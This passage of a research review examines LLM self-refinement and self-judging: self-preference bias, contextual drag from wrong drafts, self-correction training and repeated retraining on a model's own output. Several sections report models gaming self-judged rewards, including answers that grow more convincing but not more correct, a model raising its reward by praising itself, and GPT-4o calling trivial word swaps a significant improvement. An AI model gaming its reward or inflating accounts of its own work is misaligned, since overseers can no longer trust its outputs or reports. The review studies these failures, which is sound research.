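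Larger models had less self-bias. The bias levelled off after round 5 in Llama-2 70B but kept growing in the 7B and 13B versions. Accurate outside feedback helped more directly. A feedback model compared each draft with a reference translation and identified the location, type and severity of each error. With this feedback, bias was much lower and translations by all three models improved. The human score for the sentence about mice rose from −11 to −2 and then −1. But a user who already had a reference translation would rarely need the refinement loop.

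### Self-preference in newer models

The models in both experiments are now obsolete, but newer ones still favor their own output. Later studies also address a weakness in mean bias, which doesn't show whether a judge favors its own output or is lenient to everyone.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured how often judges passed outputs that had failed requirements a program could check. They divided each judge's rate for its own outputs by its rate for unrelated models' outputs, so a ratio of 1 means no favoritism. On LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, the ratio was clearly above 1 for eight of 12 judges. It was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 20 for GPT-5, even though GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct.

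GPT-5's ratio is probably so high partly because it rarely passed other models' failures, which makes the denominator small. The ratio could also be high because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. But when Pombal and colleagues compared outputs of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in every group except the easiest, where it was zero.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, asked eight models to answer 620 questions from practicing doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model had written each one. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. The difference was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.97 for Claude Opus 5. The other judges already ranked Opus's answers about second on average, and Opus nearly always ranked them first, so its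 difference could hardly have been larger.

Hiding the models' names did not reduce self-preference in a sample of 200 questions. It averaged 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown, so the judges were probably responding to style or content. Self-preference can also depend on whether judges score or rank the answers. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did on a five-point scale, but ranked them 2.22 places higher.

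Ansari and colleagues use other models as the reference point for their comparison. Their physician review is incomplete, so some of the apparent favoritism could be correct judgments of outputs that the other models underrated. Pombal and colleagues avoid this problem on coding by using real tests. Both studies show that self-preference persists in recent models, but neither ran repeated refinement, so they don't measure how fast it grows from round to round.

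### When the verdict becomes a training reward

When a model is retrained on its own judgments, its mistakes as a judge can change its weights. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* demonstrates this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The model answered grade-school maths problems in a format that left little room for reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. It wrote four answers to each training question, judged them without seeing the correct answer, and trained on pairs of accepted and rejected answers.

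On test questions, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, but accuracy stayed at about 20%. The judge accepted 65% of wrong answers before training and 91% afterwards. When the researchers used the same training method but rewarded answers for being correct instead of for being accepted by the judge, the acceptance rate did not inflate and accuracy rose by about three points. This suggests that the judge's verdicts caused the problem.

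The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and true accuracy depends on how often the generator is wrong. If p is accuracy, F the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and M the share of right answers that it rejects, then

gap = (1 − p) · F − p · M.

The gap can't exceed 1 − p, where p is the model's base accuracy. At 20% accuracy, the limit is 80 percentage points, and the gap in the experiment reached about 74. When the models had room to reason, base accuracy was between 76% and 88%, and the gap was only 9 to 13 points. Inflation can therefore be largest on problems near the limit of a model's ability, where users might most want it to improve. Even on those problems, it appeared in only three of five runs with a Gemma model.

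Self-judging can also work well before it fails. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on the same kind of maths problem. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the judge would answer "yes" when asked if a solution was correct. When the model judged its own solutions, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost matching the result of training on known answers. The base model probably had more ability for training to bring out, and it could write out its reasoning.

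But when Rentschler and Roberts continued training for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic and repetitive, with assertions that the answer was correct in place of the steps needed to work it out. Stopping early enough would avoid the collapse.

Giving the judge the correct answers to 10% of the training questions also prevented the collapse and kept accuracy stable, while 1% limited the loss to a slight decline. The logarithmic reward may help explain why so few answers were enough. A "yes" probability of 0.9 gives a reward of about −0.1, whereas a probability of 0.001 gives −6.9. The model can therefore lose far more reward for a convincing but wrong solution when the judge has the correct answer than it would gain when the judge accepts a wrong solution to another question.

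Developers of larger systems have taken a similar approach. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that a model raised its reward during training by praising itself. The model's developers based part of the reward on rule-based checks that a judge model's biases couldn't affect.

### Whether stronger or separate judges help

A stronger model is usually a more accurate judge, but not necessarily of its own work. The older results for GPT-4 and Llama-2 70B suggest that capability reduces the problem, while GPT-5's verdicts on its own code suggest that a very accurate judge can still favor its own work. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found a similar pattern in tests of 37 models on nine benchmarks. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or related models, and slightly less likely to accept wrong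 answers from unrelated models.

The same study provides the main support for using separate judges. It measures a judge's usefulness by its verifier gain, which is the accuracy of the answers it accepts minus the accuracy of all answers. Suppose 60% of answers are right and a judge accepts 90% of those. If it also accepts 20% of the wrong answers, 87% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 27 points. If it accepts 70% of the wrong answers, only 66% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 6 points.

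Lu and colleagues found the smallest gains when models checked their own answers and the largest when they checked answers from other model families. Gains also shrank as the two models' answers became more similar. Shared blind spots may not be the only reason, because Qwen3 and DeepSeek models already used phrases associated with self-checking in 96% and 73% of their solutions. Another check by the same model may therefore have had few errors left to find.

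Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested reviewers on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6 and containing 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But this was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining different models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Claude.

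Giving the same model a fresh conversation made little difference in this test. Song measured performance with F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that are real. F1 was 27.1% when Claude reviewed its work in the original conversation and 28.6% in a new one, which is not a significant difference. Song's earlier paper, *Cross-Context Review* (2026), had favored fresh sessions. The essay experiment found a large effect of context, but its judge also had to score repeated rewrites.

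Most of the evidence against relying on separate judges comes from training experiments. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* tested other judges on wrong answers that Qwen3 wrote before and after it trained on its own verdicts. The table gives the percentage of these wrong answers that each judge accepted.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, judging itself | 65.1 | 90.6 |
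| Qwen3-14B | 56.9 | 76.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 | 56.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4 | 91.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 43.8 | 55.2 |

The generator had learned to satisfy only its own judge, but the other judges also accepted more of its wrong answers. Llama's acceptance rate for wrong answers rose least, but it also accepted fewer right answers after training, and the gap between the two rates fell from 27 points to 8. Training directly against the panel of three made things worse, and by the end all three accepted 73% of the wrong answers. Rentschler and Roberts also tried averaging the verdicts of four models from different families, and accuracy still collapsed.

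Correlated errors limit how much a panel can add. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check labels for e-commerce data and found an average correlation of 0.36, which makes them worth about 2.6 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.36, or about 2.8. The correlation was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them, so a judge from a new family adds more than another from the same one, but its errors still overlap with the rest. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven families were worth only two to two and a half votes.

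Panels can still be useful. The one in *SynthAVE* was more accurate than any single judge, and a committee of five models in tests by Pombal and colleagues reduced self-preference without eliminating it. But models' errors may not become more independent as models improve. Song cites an analysis of over 350 models by Kim and colleagues, which found that larger and more accurate models had more correlated errors. On one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

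The difference between one-off checks and repeated optimization may explain why these results seem to conflict. Lu et al. and Song tested judges on work that nobody had optimized to pass. In that setting, a model from another family often catches errors that the original model misses. Training against a judge favors errors that the judge can't detect, and many of those also fool other models. A separate judge is therefore likely to help more as a check after one or two rounds than as the target of a long series of revisions.

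Changing the judging method may help more than changing the judge model. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, requiring the judge to solve each problem before comparing answers also worked when its verdict was the training reward. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over two retraining cycles, but the generator's accuracy did not improve. The judge could solve 93% of the problems, probably because it had room to reason and the generator did not. On harder coding tasks, solving first helped an 8-billion-parameter judge but made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse, because most of the smaller judge's solutions were wrong. The method also needs a definite answer to compare, which an essay doesn't have.

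## How earlier drafts in the prompt change what the model writes

In self-refinement, the model writes its first draft from a prompt that contains only the question. Every later version comes from a prompt that also contains the model's own drafts and criticisms. Suppose the question takes 100 words, each draft 500 and each criticism 200. In a loop that keeps its whole history, as *Self-Refine* does, the prompt for the third rewrite is 2,200 words long, and the model wrote 95% of it. The model's weights are the same, but its inputs have shifted, so its accuracy when given only the question may no longer predict how well it does in later rounds.

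When earlier drafts in the prompt contain mistakes, the generator tends to repeat them. The judge evaluates text that the generator has revised in response to the judge's earlier feedback, so the remaining errors are increasingly ones the judge misses.

In *Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training*, Bao, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured a related problem across three retraining cycles. They asked the model from each cycle to critique answers from all three models. The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's critique accuracy as a percentage.

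| Judge | Answers from cycle 1 | Answers from cycle 2 | Answers from cycle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle 1 model | 25.1 | 24.8 | 19.6 |
| Cycle 2 model | 31.5 | 26.2 | 19.3 |
| Cycle 3 model | 30.6 | 32.5 | 24.8 |

The models from cycles 2 and 3 were better at judging the previous cycle's answers than their own, partly because the cycle 3 answers were hard for every judge to assess. But the cycle 2 model also scored 5.3 points lower on its own answers than on cycle 1's, and the other two judges had no such trouble with the cycle 2 answers. It may have trained on the wrong kind of mistake, or it may have missed the same mistakes as a judge that it made when answering. In DeepSeek-Math-7B, the same comparison shows a drop of only 1.5 points.

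### Measuring contextual drag

Contextual drag is the loss of accuracy caused by having a wrong draft in the prompt. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured it in 11 models on eight tasks: four sets of competition maths problems (AIME and HMMT, 2024 and 2025), science questions (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU-Redux), reasoning about code, and the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle. Because of the cost, they tested the three commercial models only on the maths problems.

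For each task, the researchers collected answers from the three strongest open models and kept only the problems on which those models had produced at least two right and two wrong answers. Each of the 11 models then answered every problem 16 times each with no draft, one wrong draft, and two wrong drafts in the prompt. Prompts with a draft included instructions to check it step by step, give a verdict, and write a complete solution. The table shows selected results as percentages.

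| Model and task (number of problems) | Clean prompt | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, AIME 2024 (10) | 88.8 | 88.1 | 86.3 |
| GPT-5, HMMT 2025 (21) | 91.1 | 84.8 | 85.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, AIME 2025 (13) | 94.2 | 90.4 | 92.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2024 (10) | 66.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, AIME 2024 (10) | 51.9 | 17.5 | 21.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, HMMT 2024 (16) | 21.9 | 22.3 | 27.0 |
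| Nemotron-32B, MMLU-Redux (569) | 67.3 | 32.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, Game of 24 (653) | 78.5 | 43.4 | 25.5 |

With an earlier draft in the prompt, most open models lost 10 to 20 points on the maths problems and often more on the other tasks. There were a few exceptions, such as Qwen3-8B's small gain on HMMT 2024. More attempts didn't remove the problem. GPT-OSS-20B's chance of getting at least one of five attempts right on AIME 2024 fell from 83% to 40% when the prompt contained a wrong draft.

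On ten AIME 2024 problems, GPT-5 lost one right answer out of 160 attempts, and GPT-OSS-20B lost 55. The difference is large, but ten problems is a small sample, and GPT-5 lost about six points on each of the 2025 sets. The problems were also of medium difficulty for the open models and so fairly easy for GPT-5. Some of GPT-5's apparent robustness could come from this, because a model may be harder to mislead on a problem it nearly always solves.

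The selection also means these losses don't apply to whole benchmarks. The MMLU-Redux figures, for example, cover only 569 of 2,629 questions. On easy questions, most first drafts are correct, and a correct draft helps. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on the AIME 2024 problems was 73.1% with a correct draft in the prompt and 51.9% with a clean prompt.

Many of the drafts came from models other than the one being tested, so this part of the study only partly tests self-refinement. Cheng and colleagues therefore also ran GPT-OSS-20B in a loop, with the model's previous answer, right or wrong, included in each new prompt. Accuracy, averaged over 16 series, gradually declined. With majority voting, which takes the most common of several independent answers, accuracy rose steadily as the number of answers grew.

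The AIME 2024 figures suggest why the loop's accuracy declined. If 51.9% of the drafts are right, and the model then scores 73.1% after a right draft and 17.5% after a wrong one, accuracy after one round is about 46%, because right drafts don't help enough to make up for the wrong ones. Since this is below the drafts' 51.9%, the model would do better to ignore its draft and start again.

### Copied structure

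The Game of 24 shows what the models carry over from a wrong draft. The player must use basic arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers, using each number once. Any attempt can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the tips and the operations where branches meet. Tree edit distance is the smallest number of changes needed to turn one tree into another. With the numbers 4, 7, 8 and 8, for example, (7 + 8 ÷ 8) × 4 equals 32. Changing the plus to a minus gives 24, so the two trees are a distance of one apart.

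Cheng and colleagues found that solutions written with a wrong draft in the prompt were closer to that draft than solutions written from a clean prompt. Removing the prompt's permission to reuse sound ideas from the draft made little difference. Accuracy also fell sharply, so the models were often keeping parts of the draft that they needed to abandon. Closeness alone would not show this, since a small correction also stays close to the draft.

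Code models also stay close to their earlier drafts. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) compared small models' retries with the failed program in the prompt to retries from scratch. Including the program raised the similarity between consecutive attempts by 0.30 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the share of nearly identical retries rose from 2–14% to 33–68%. The effect was about equally strong in all the sizes tested, but it did less damage in the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, because its failed programs were better starting points.

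Precise feedback doesn't reliably prevent repetition. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026), a program gave models exact feedback on how their text had missed a requirement, such as a set length. Between 79% and 90% of the failed series of attempts repeated an earlier output in full. Among series still unsolved after four rounds, those with more repeats were much less likely to succeed in the next four. Repetition may not have caused the failures, because a requirement the model can't meet would lead to both.

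### When the model knows the draft is wrong

Telling the model that the draft was wrong should fix contextual drag if the model is only failing to notice errors. Cheng and colleagues tried this with a prompt that called the draft incorrect several times and warned the model not to copy its answer. In a separate test, they left out both this warning and the instruction to check the draft. The table compares the results with one wrong draft.

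| Model and task | Clean prompt | Told to check the draft | Not told to check | Told it is wrong, and to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2024 | 66.3 | 43.8 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, AIME 2024 | 51.9 | 17.5 | 41.3 | 17.5 |
| Nemotron-32B, AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 67.5 | 66.9 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 65.0 | 41.3 | 43.8 | 48.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Game of 24 | 78.3 | 41.6 | 39.8 | 74.4 |
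| Nemotron-32B, MMLU-Redux | 67.3 | 32.7 | 24.8 | 80.3 |

The warning often helped, but it rarely brought accuracy back to the level of a clean prompt, and it made GPT-OSS-120B worse on AIME 2024. Nemotron-32B did better on MMLU-Redux with the warning than with a clean prompt, probably because the questions are multiple-choice and the warning ruled out one option.

GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 51.9% to 17.5% with a draft and an instruction to check it in the prompt. With the draft but not the instruction, its accuracy in the table was 41.3%, so the instruction accounts for more of the fall than the draft does. The same was true on the other three maths sets. For Nemotron-32B and Qwen3-32B, the draft caused nearly all of the fall in accuracy on AIME 2024.

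Noticing the error on its own didn't always help a model. Cheng and colleagues looked only at attempts in which the model had correctly called the draft wrong. In those attempts, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on AIME 2024 was still only 28.5%, while Nemotron-32B's was 93.3%, higher than with a clean prompt. Selecting attempts this way favors those that were already going well, so GPT-OSS-20B's low score is stronger evidence than Nemotron-32B's high one.

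Finding an error and replacing it with something better are separate skills. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) compared revision by people and by language models, and found that the skill that limited a model varied with the model and the task. It describes self-revision as "conditioned re-generation", in which the model writes a new answer influenced by the old one.

### Cleaning the prompt or training the model to start again

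Cheng and colleagues tried two kinds of remedy. The first cleans up the draft before the model uses it. In one version, Revise, the model rewrites the draft, then solves the problem with the new draft in its context. In the other, Filter, the model plans a strategy from a clean prompt, keeps only the steps of the draft that fit the plan, and uses those steps to solve the problem.

Filter was more reliable than Revise. On GPQA, Qwen3-32B scored 57.6% with a clean prompt and 34.2% with a wrong draft in the prompt. Filter raised the score to 58.4%, but Revise lowered it further, to 27.0%, presumably because the draft influenced the model's rewrite. But on code reasoning, the same model with Filter still scored 13 points below its clean-prompt score. Both methods at least double the computation needed for an answer, while a fresh attempt from a clean prompt needs less and is often as good.

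The second remedy was to train GPT-OSS-20B to start again when it found an error in a draft. Half of the 80,000 training examples had correct drafts and showed the model checking the draft and reusing its answer. The other half had wrong drafts and showed the model finding the error, then solving the problem as if the draft weren't there.

When the prompt contained a wrong draft, training raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 17.5% to 40.6%, but by 2 to 7 points on the other three maths sets. When the draft was correct, training lowered accuracy by 22 to 28 points on all four sets. If half of the drafts were correct, these changes would cancel out on AIME 2024 and lower average accuracy on the other sets by about ten points. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers raised accuracy by 2 to 5 points when the draft was wrong.

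Removing old drafts from the prompt can also remove useful text, so whether they help or harm depends on which parts remain. *AhaPro* (2026) tested Qwen 3.7 Plus and Qwen 3.8 Max on picture puzzles where they had gone wrong partway through. Deleting their earlier reasoning made them 32 and 39 percentage points less likely to keep the wrong answer, but only slightly more likely to find the right one. It also led to more errors on puzzles they had been solving correctly. In *Task presentation and execution paths shape LLM mathematical performance* (2026), text from failed maths attempts improved later answers, and excerpts from the end of an attempt helped more than those from the beginning.

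### When the wording settles and when it doesn't

Text that goes through the same model repeatedly tends to move towards wording that the model is more likely to produce. Wu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts from a 2025 machine-learning conference ten times each. They told it to improve clarity and style while keeping every claim and number. Each prompt contained only the title and the latest version.

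They measured the size of each edit as the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one version into the next, divided by the length of the longer version. With t = 0 for the first revision, the average edit closely followed

Δ(t) = 0.0585 · e^(−0.923t) + 0.007.

The curve's first term shrinks by about 60% with each revision. The curve gives edits of 6.6%, 3.0%, 1.6% and 1.1% in the first four rounds, then settles near 0.7%, or changes to punctuation or a few words. Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, almost eliminated these small edits. At temperature zero, every abstract eventually went through a round unchanged, after an average of 2.6 rounds.

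A text can stop changing while it still contains errors, so Wu and colleagues also checked quality by having Gemini 3.5 Flash compare the original, the first revision and the tenth for ten of the abstracts. It ranked the tenth revision best every time. Its average score for scientific style rose from 3.5 out of 5 to 4.1 after one revision and 5.0 after ten. The second increase is large given how few edits the model made after the first round. Without human raters, it's hard to know whether the abstracts improved that much or the two models favor similar writing.

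A model can also keep changing its wording round after round. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt. In each round, it drafted a new version, tried it in test conversations, and either adopted it or declared that it was finished. Across 54 runs, the two Claude models always declared that they were finished, usually within a few rounds, while GPT-4o did so in only one of its nine runs.

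Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run to 101 rounds, and the model still didn't stop revising. The prompt stayed at 200 to 300 words, but about 30% of its distinct words were new each round. The model made these changes even though the tests had not shown any fault in the previous version. In round 50, for example, GPT-4o kept the same eight sections, changed "Enhanced" to "Unbounded" and "Innovative" to "Pioneering", and described the result as a significant improvement.

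To test whether such changes affected the answers, Stroganov generated new answers to the models' own test questions under the old and new prompts. The same model then judged each pair without being told which prompt produced which answer. Stroganov counted a preference only if it stayed the same when the answers were swapped. The table compares these results with the overlap in vocabulary between successive prompts, where 1 means they use exactly the same words. Gemini 3 Pro was no longer available for this test.

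| Model | Overlap in vocabulary | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Grok-4 | Above 0.9 after a few rounds | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | Mostly 0.85–0.99 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Too few versions to tell | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Too few versions to tell | 7 | 1 | 2 |

GPT-4o changed its wording most, with no detectable effect on its answers. GPT-5.1 changed its vocabulary much less, but its answers more often got worse because its prompts grew longer and led to wordier, less concrete replies. The size of an edit is therefore a poor predictor of its effect on quality.

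GPT-4o's 20 ties out of 20 are weaker evidence than they seem, because its preference flipped every time the answers swapped places. It may have been choosing by position and missing real differences. The Claude models' wins came mostly from their first prompt, which replaced an empty one, so they provide little evidence about later rounds.

### Why training on collected mistakes doesn't teach self-correction

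Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, found that training a model on many examples of wrong answers followed by corrections works poorly as a fix for these problems. They collected answers and revisions from Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, a set of competition problems, and trained the model on them in two ways. STaR used the cases in which the model had successfully corrected itself. Pair-SFT matched wrong answers with separately generated right ones. They also tried adding examples in which a right answer stayed right.

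The table compares these methods with SCoRe, their own method, which uses reinforcement learning. "Repaired" and "spoiled" are percentages of all problems.

| Training | First answer | Revised answer | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| STaR with right-to-right examples | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
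| Pair-SFT with right-to-right examples | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Training on collected corrections mostly taught the model not to change its answers. When the training data included examples in which both the first and second answers were right, the model trained with Pair-SFT changed no answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Kumar and colleagues call this "behavior collapse".

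The other problem was distribution shift. The collected mistakes came from the model before training, and the trained model makes different ones. As Pair-SFT training went on, the model got better at correcting the old model's answers and worse at correcting its own. Its first-answer accuracy barely changed, so the kind of mistake probably shifted rather than the number.

Tests on code also show that a model can get better at repairing another model's programs while getting worse at revising its own. After Pair-SFT training, Gemini 1.0 Pro repaired 59.8% of another model's faulty programs, up from 47.3%. But revising its own programs now lowered its accuracy by 1.8 points, whereas before the training it had raised accuracy by 3.0. The two tests used different sets of problems, which might explain part of the difference. With SCoRe, another training method, the model repaired a similar 60.6%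 of the other model's programs and gained 12.2 points from revising its own.

SCoRe avoids the mismatch by training on-policy, which means that the model practices on answers it has just written. This alone doesn't prevent behavior collapse, because a model can earn the same reward by writing the best first answer it can and then leaving it unchanged. SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. The first rewards good revisions while using a KL penalty to keep the first answers close to the original model's. The second rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the revision of

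α · (r₂ − r₁),

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Correcting a wrong answer then earns 1 + α, keeping a right one earns 1, and spoiling a right one costs α. Without the first stage, the gain from revision on MATH fell from 4.4 points to 2.2, and without the bonus it fell to 2.6.

Revising lowered the untrained model's accuracy by 11.2 points but raised the SCoRe-trained model's by 4.4. Of that 15.6-point difference, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones.

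Bao and colleagues extended on-policy training to the criticism. Their model writes an answer, a criticism and several corrections, and the reward for the criticism is the share of corrections that are right. With this training, revision raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on a MATH test from 71.3% to 76.6%. In their own runs of the earlier methods, revision raised accuracy by 2.7 points with SCoRe and lowered it by 1.3 points with Pair-SFT.

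Test accuracy rose and then fell for a version trained on a fixed set of first answers, while the on-policy version kept improving until it levelled off. This is consistent with a growing mismatch between the stored answers and the model's current ones. But fixing the first answers also stopped the model from exploring new ways to solve the problems, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

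Kumar and colleagues trained SCoRe for only one revision. In a second round, the model would revise an answer it had already revised, a kind of input that was not part of its training. They warn that later rounds may be less effective than the first.

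## What repeated retraining on a model's own output does to its abilities

There is better evidence that the gains from repeated retraining run out after two or three cycles than that the model loses ability at that point.

### One cycle and the data for the next

In each retraining cycle, the model samples several answers to each question and a judge scores them. Training can then use the scores in two main ways. Supervised fine-tuning keeps only the accepted answers and makes them more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) pairs better answers with worse ones and makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. The next cycle samples from the updated model, so its data reflect the judge's earlier choices.

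Suppose a share p of the model's answers to one question is right, and the judge accepts a share a of the right answers and b of the wrong ones. Among the accepted answers, the share that is right is

p′ = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

If training copies the accepted answers exactly, the model starts the next cycle at p′. The odds of a right answer, p/(1 − p), are then a/b times what they were. A judge that accepts right answers three times as often as wrong ones triples the odds every cycle. On a question where the judge accepts wrong answers more often than right ones, b is larger than a, so the odds shrink every cycle and right answers gradually disappear from the data.

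Even a perfect judge leaves the training data unbalanced, because easy questions supply more correct solutions than hard ones. In *Better, Faster*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) sampled ten solutions to each of about 8,300 medical licensing questions from MedQA. Their strongest model, Qwen2.5-7B, found no correct solution to more than 500 of them. Those questions add no training examples, while a question the model always gets right adds ten.

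Zhong and colleagues found that a smaller Qwen2.5 model trained on the most repetitive correct solution to each question was less accurate and wrote longer answers than one trained on a randomly chosen correct solution.

### The generation-verification gap

The generation-verification gap is the gain in quality from reweighting a model's outputs by a verifier's scores. Song and colleagues define it for a generator f and a verifier g as

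gap(f, g) = J(f[w]) − J(f),

where J is average true quality and f[w] is the generator's output after weighting by g's scores. With a pass-or-fail verifier, the weight is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, so the gap is much like the verifier gain that Lu and colleagues measured.

The weighting is done separately for each question. With p, a and b as before, the gap on one question is

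p(1 − p)(a − b) / (pa + (1 − p)b).

The gap is zero if the verifier can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones (a = b). It is also zero if the model's answers to the question are all right or all wrong, because choosing among them then makes no difference. The gap can therefore close even if the verifier gets no worse.

Song and colleagues measure the gap before training because accuracy after training can be misleading. In their 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, accuracy rose by more than the gap after one cycle. The extra gain came from learning to put answers in the format the test required.

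Before testing repeated retraining, "Mind the Gap: Examining the Self-Improvement Capabilities of Large Language Models" sampled 128 answers per question from a range of models and measured the gap, which is how much accuracy rises when a model filters its answers using its own judgments. The weakest models, such as Qwen-1.5 0.5B and Llama-2 7B, had no positive gap with nearly every method of judging. On trivia questions, the gap was under one point at every size of Qwen-2 tested, probably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either. On small sudoku puzzles, Qwen-2 72B solved only 8.8% but had a gap of 17 points, while the smaller Qwen-2 models had almost none.

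They then ran repeated cycles on GSM8K with four sizes of Qwen-1.5, from 7 to 72 billion parameters. In each cycle, the model reasoned briefly about each of its answers, judged it, and was trained on the ones it accepted. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three cycles, at a similar rate in all four sizes. The same drop appeared on MATH.

The number of cycles before the gap neared zero depended on how the model scored answers. When the 7B model scored them by the probability it gave to the word "Correct", without reasoning first, the gap was close to zero after one cycle.

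In these experiments, accuracy did not collapse, but pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, rose for small k and fell for large k. Song and colleagues suspect that it fell because the model fails to recognize rare correct answers and settles on wrong ones.

A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose half the model's answers to each question are right at first. On 70% of the questions, the judge accepts right answers three times as often as wrong ones, and on the other 30% it does the reverse. Assume also that training copies the accepted answers exactly and that the judge never changes.

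| Percentage | Start | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (pass@1) | 50.0 | 60.0 | 66.0 | 68.6 |
| Gap available for the next cycle | 10.0 | 6.0 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| At least one of ten right (pass@10) | 99.9 | 98.3 | 89.5 | 79.1 |

Accuracy approaches 70% and stays there. The model's answers become consistent, but they are right only on the questions it judges well. Pass@10 falls because the model gives fewer and fewer right answers to the other questions, which leaves later cycles with few right answers to select. In the real models, diversity fell as the gains stopped, but the example doesn't prove that the first caused the second.

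### A drop in the third cycle

A clearer loss appears in Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*. Their method, DICE, needs no separate reward model. It scores an answer by how much more likely the last round of DPO made it:

score = β log(new probability / old probability) − α × length.

The constant β sets the scale, and α penalizes long answers. Without the penalty, winning answers averaged 1,031 characters longer than losing ones. In each cycle, the model wrote 16 answers to every prompt. DPO then trained it on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, mixed with some pairs from an existing preference dataset.

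Chen and colleagues ran three cycles on two models that had already been trained with DPO once. For comparison, they ran a version that prompted the model to score its own answers from 0 to 5. The table gives the percentage of the models' answers that GPT-4 Turbo preferred to its own, adjusted for length.

| Model and judge | Start | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, DICE | 12.69 | 19.03 | 20.71 | 14.02 |
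| Zephyr 7B, prompted scores | 12.69 | 15.36 | 14.14 | 13.95 |
| Llama-3 8B, DICE | 18.20 | 25.08 | 27.55 | 20.61 |
| Llama-3 8B, prompted scores | 18.20 | 20.30 | 21.80 | 16.86 |

With DICE, both models lost nearly seven points in cycle 3, most of what they had gained. These points measure the quality of answers to general instructions, which the training was meant to improve, although GPT-4 Turbo's preferences are only a stand-in for people's. Of the four runs, only Llama with prompted scores ended below its starting score.

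Errors in the judge are a likely cause of the drop. In the first cycle, DICE's scores matched GPT-4o's preferences on 69.8% of 500 pairs, so about three in ten pairs may have trained the model to prefer the worse response. Chen and colleagues also used the same prompts in every cycle, and suggest that new ones might have reduced the drop.

A loss this large can occur without self-generated answers. When Chen and colleagues trained Zephyr for two rounds on the existing preference data alone, its score rose to 13.40 and then fell to 4.96, though Llama improved in both rounds of the same training. Some of the damage in later cycles could therefore come from too much DPO rather than from the model's own output, at least for Zephyr.

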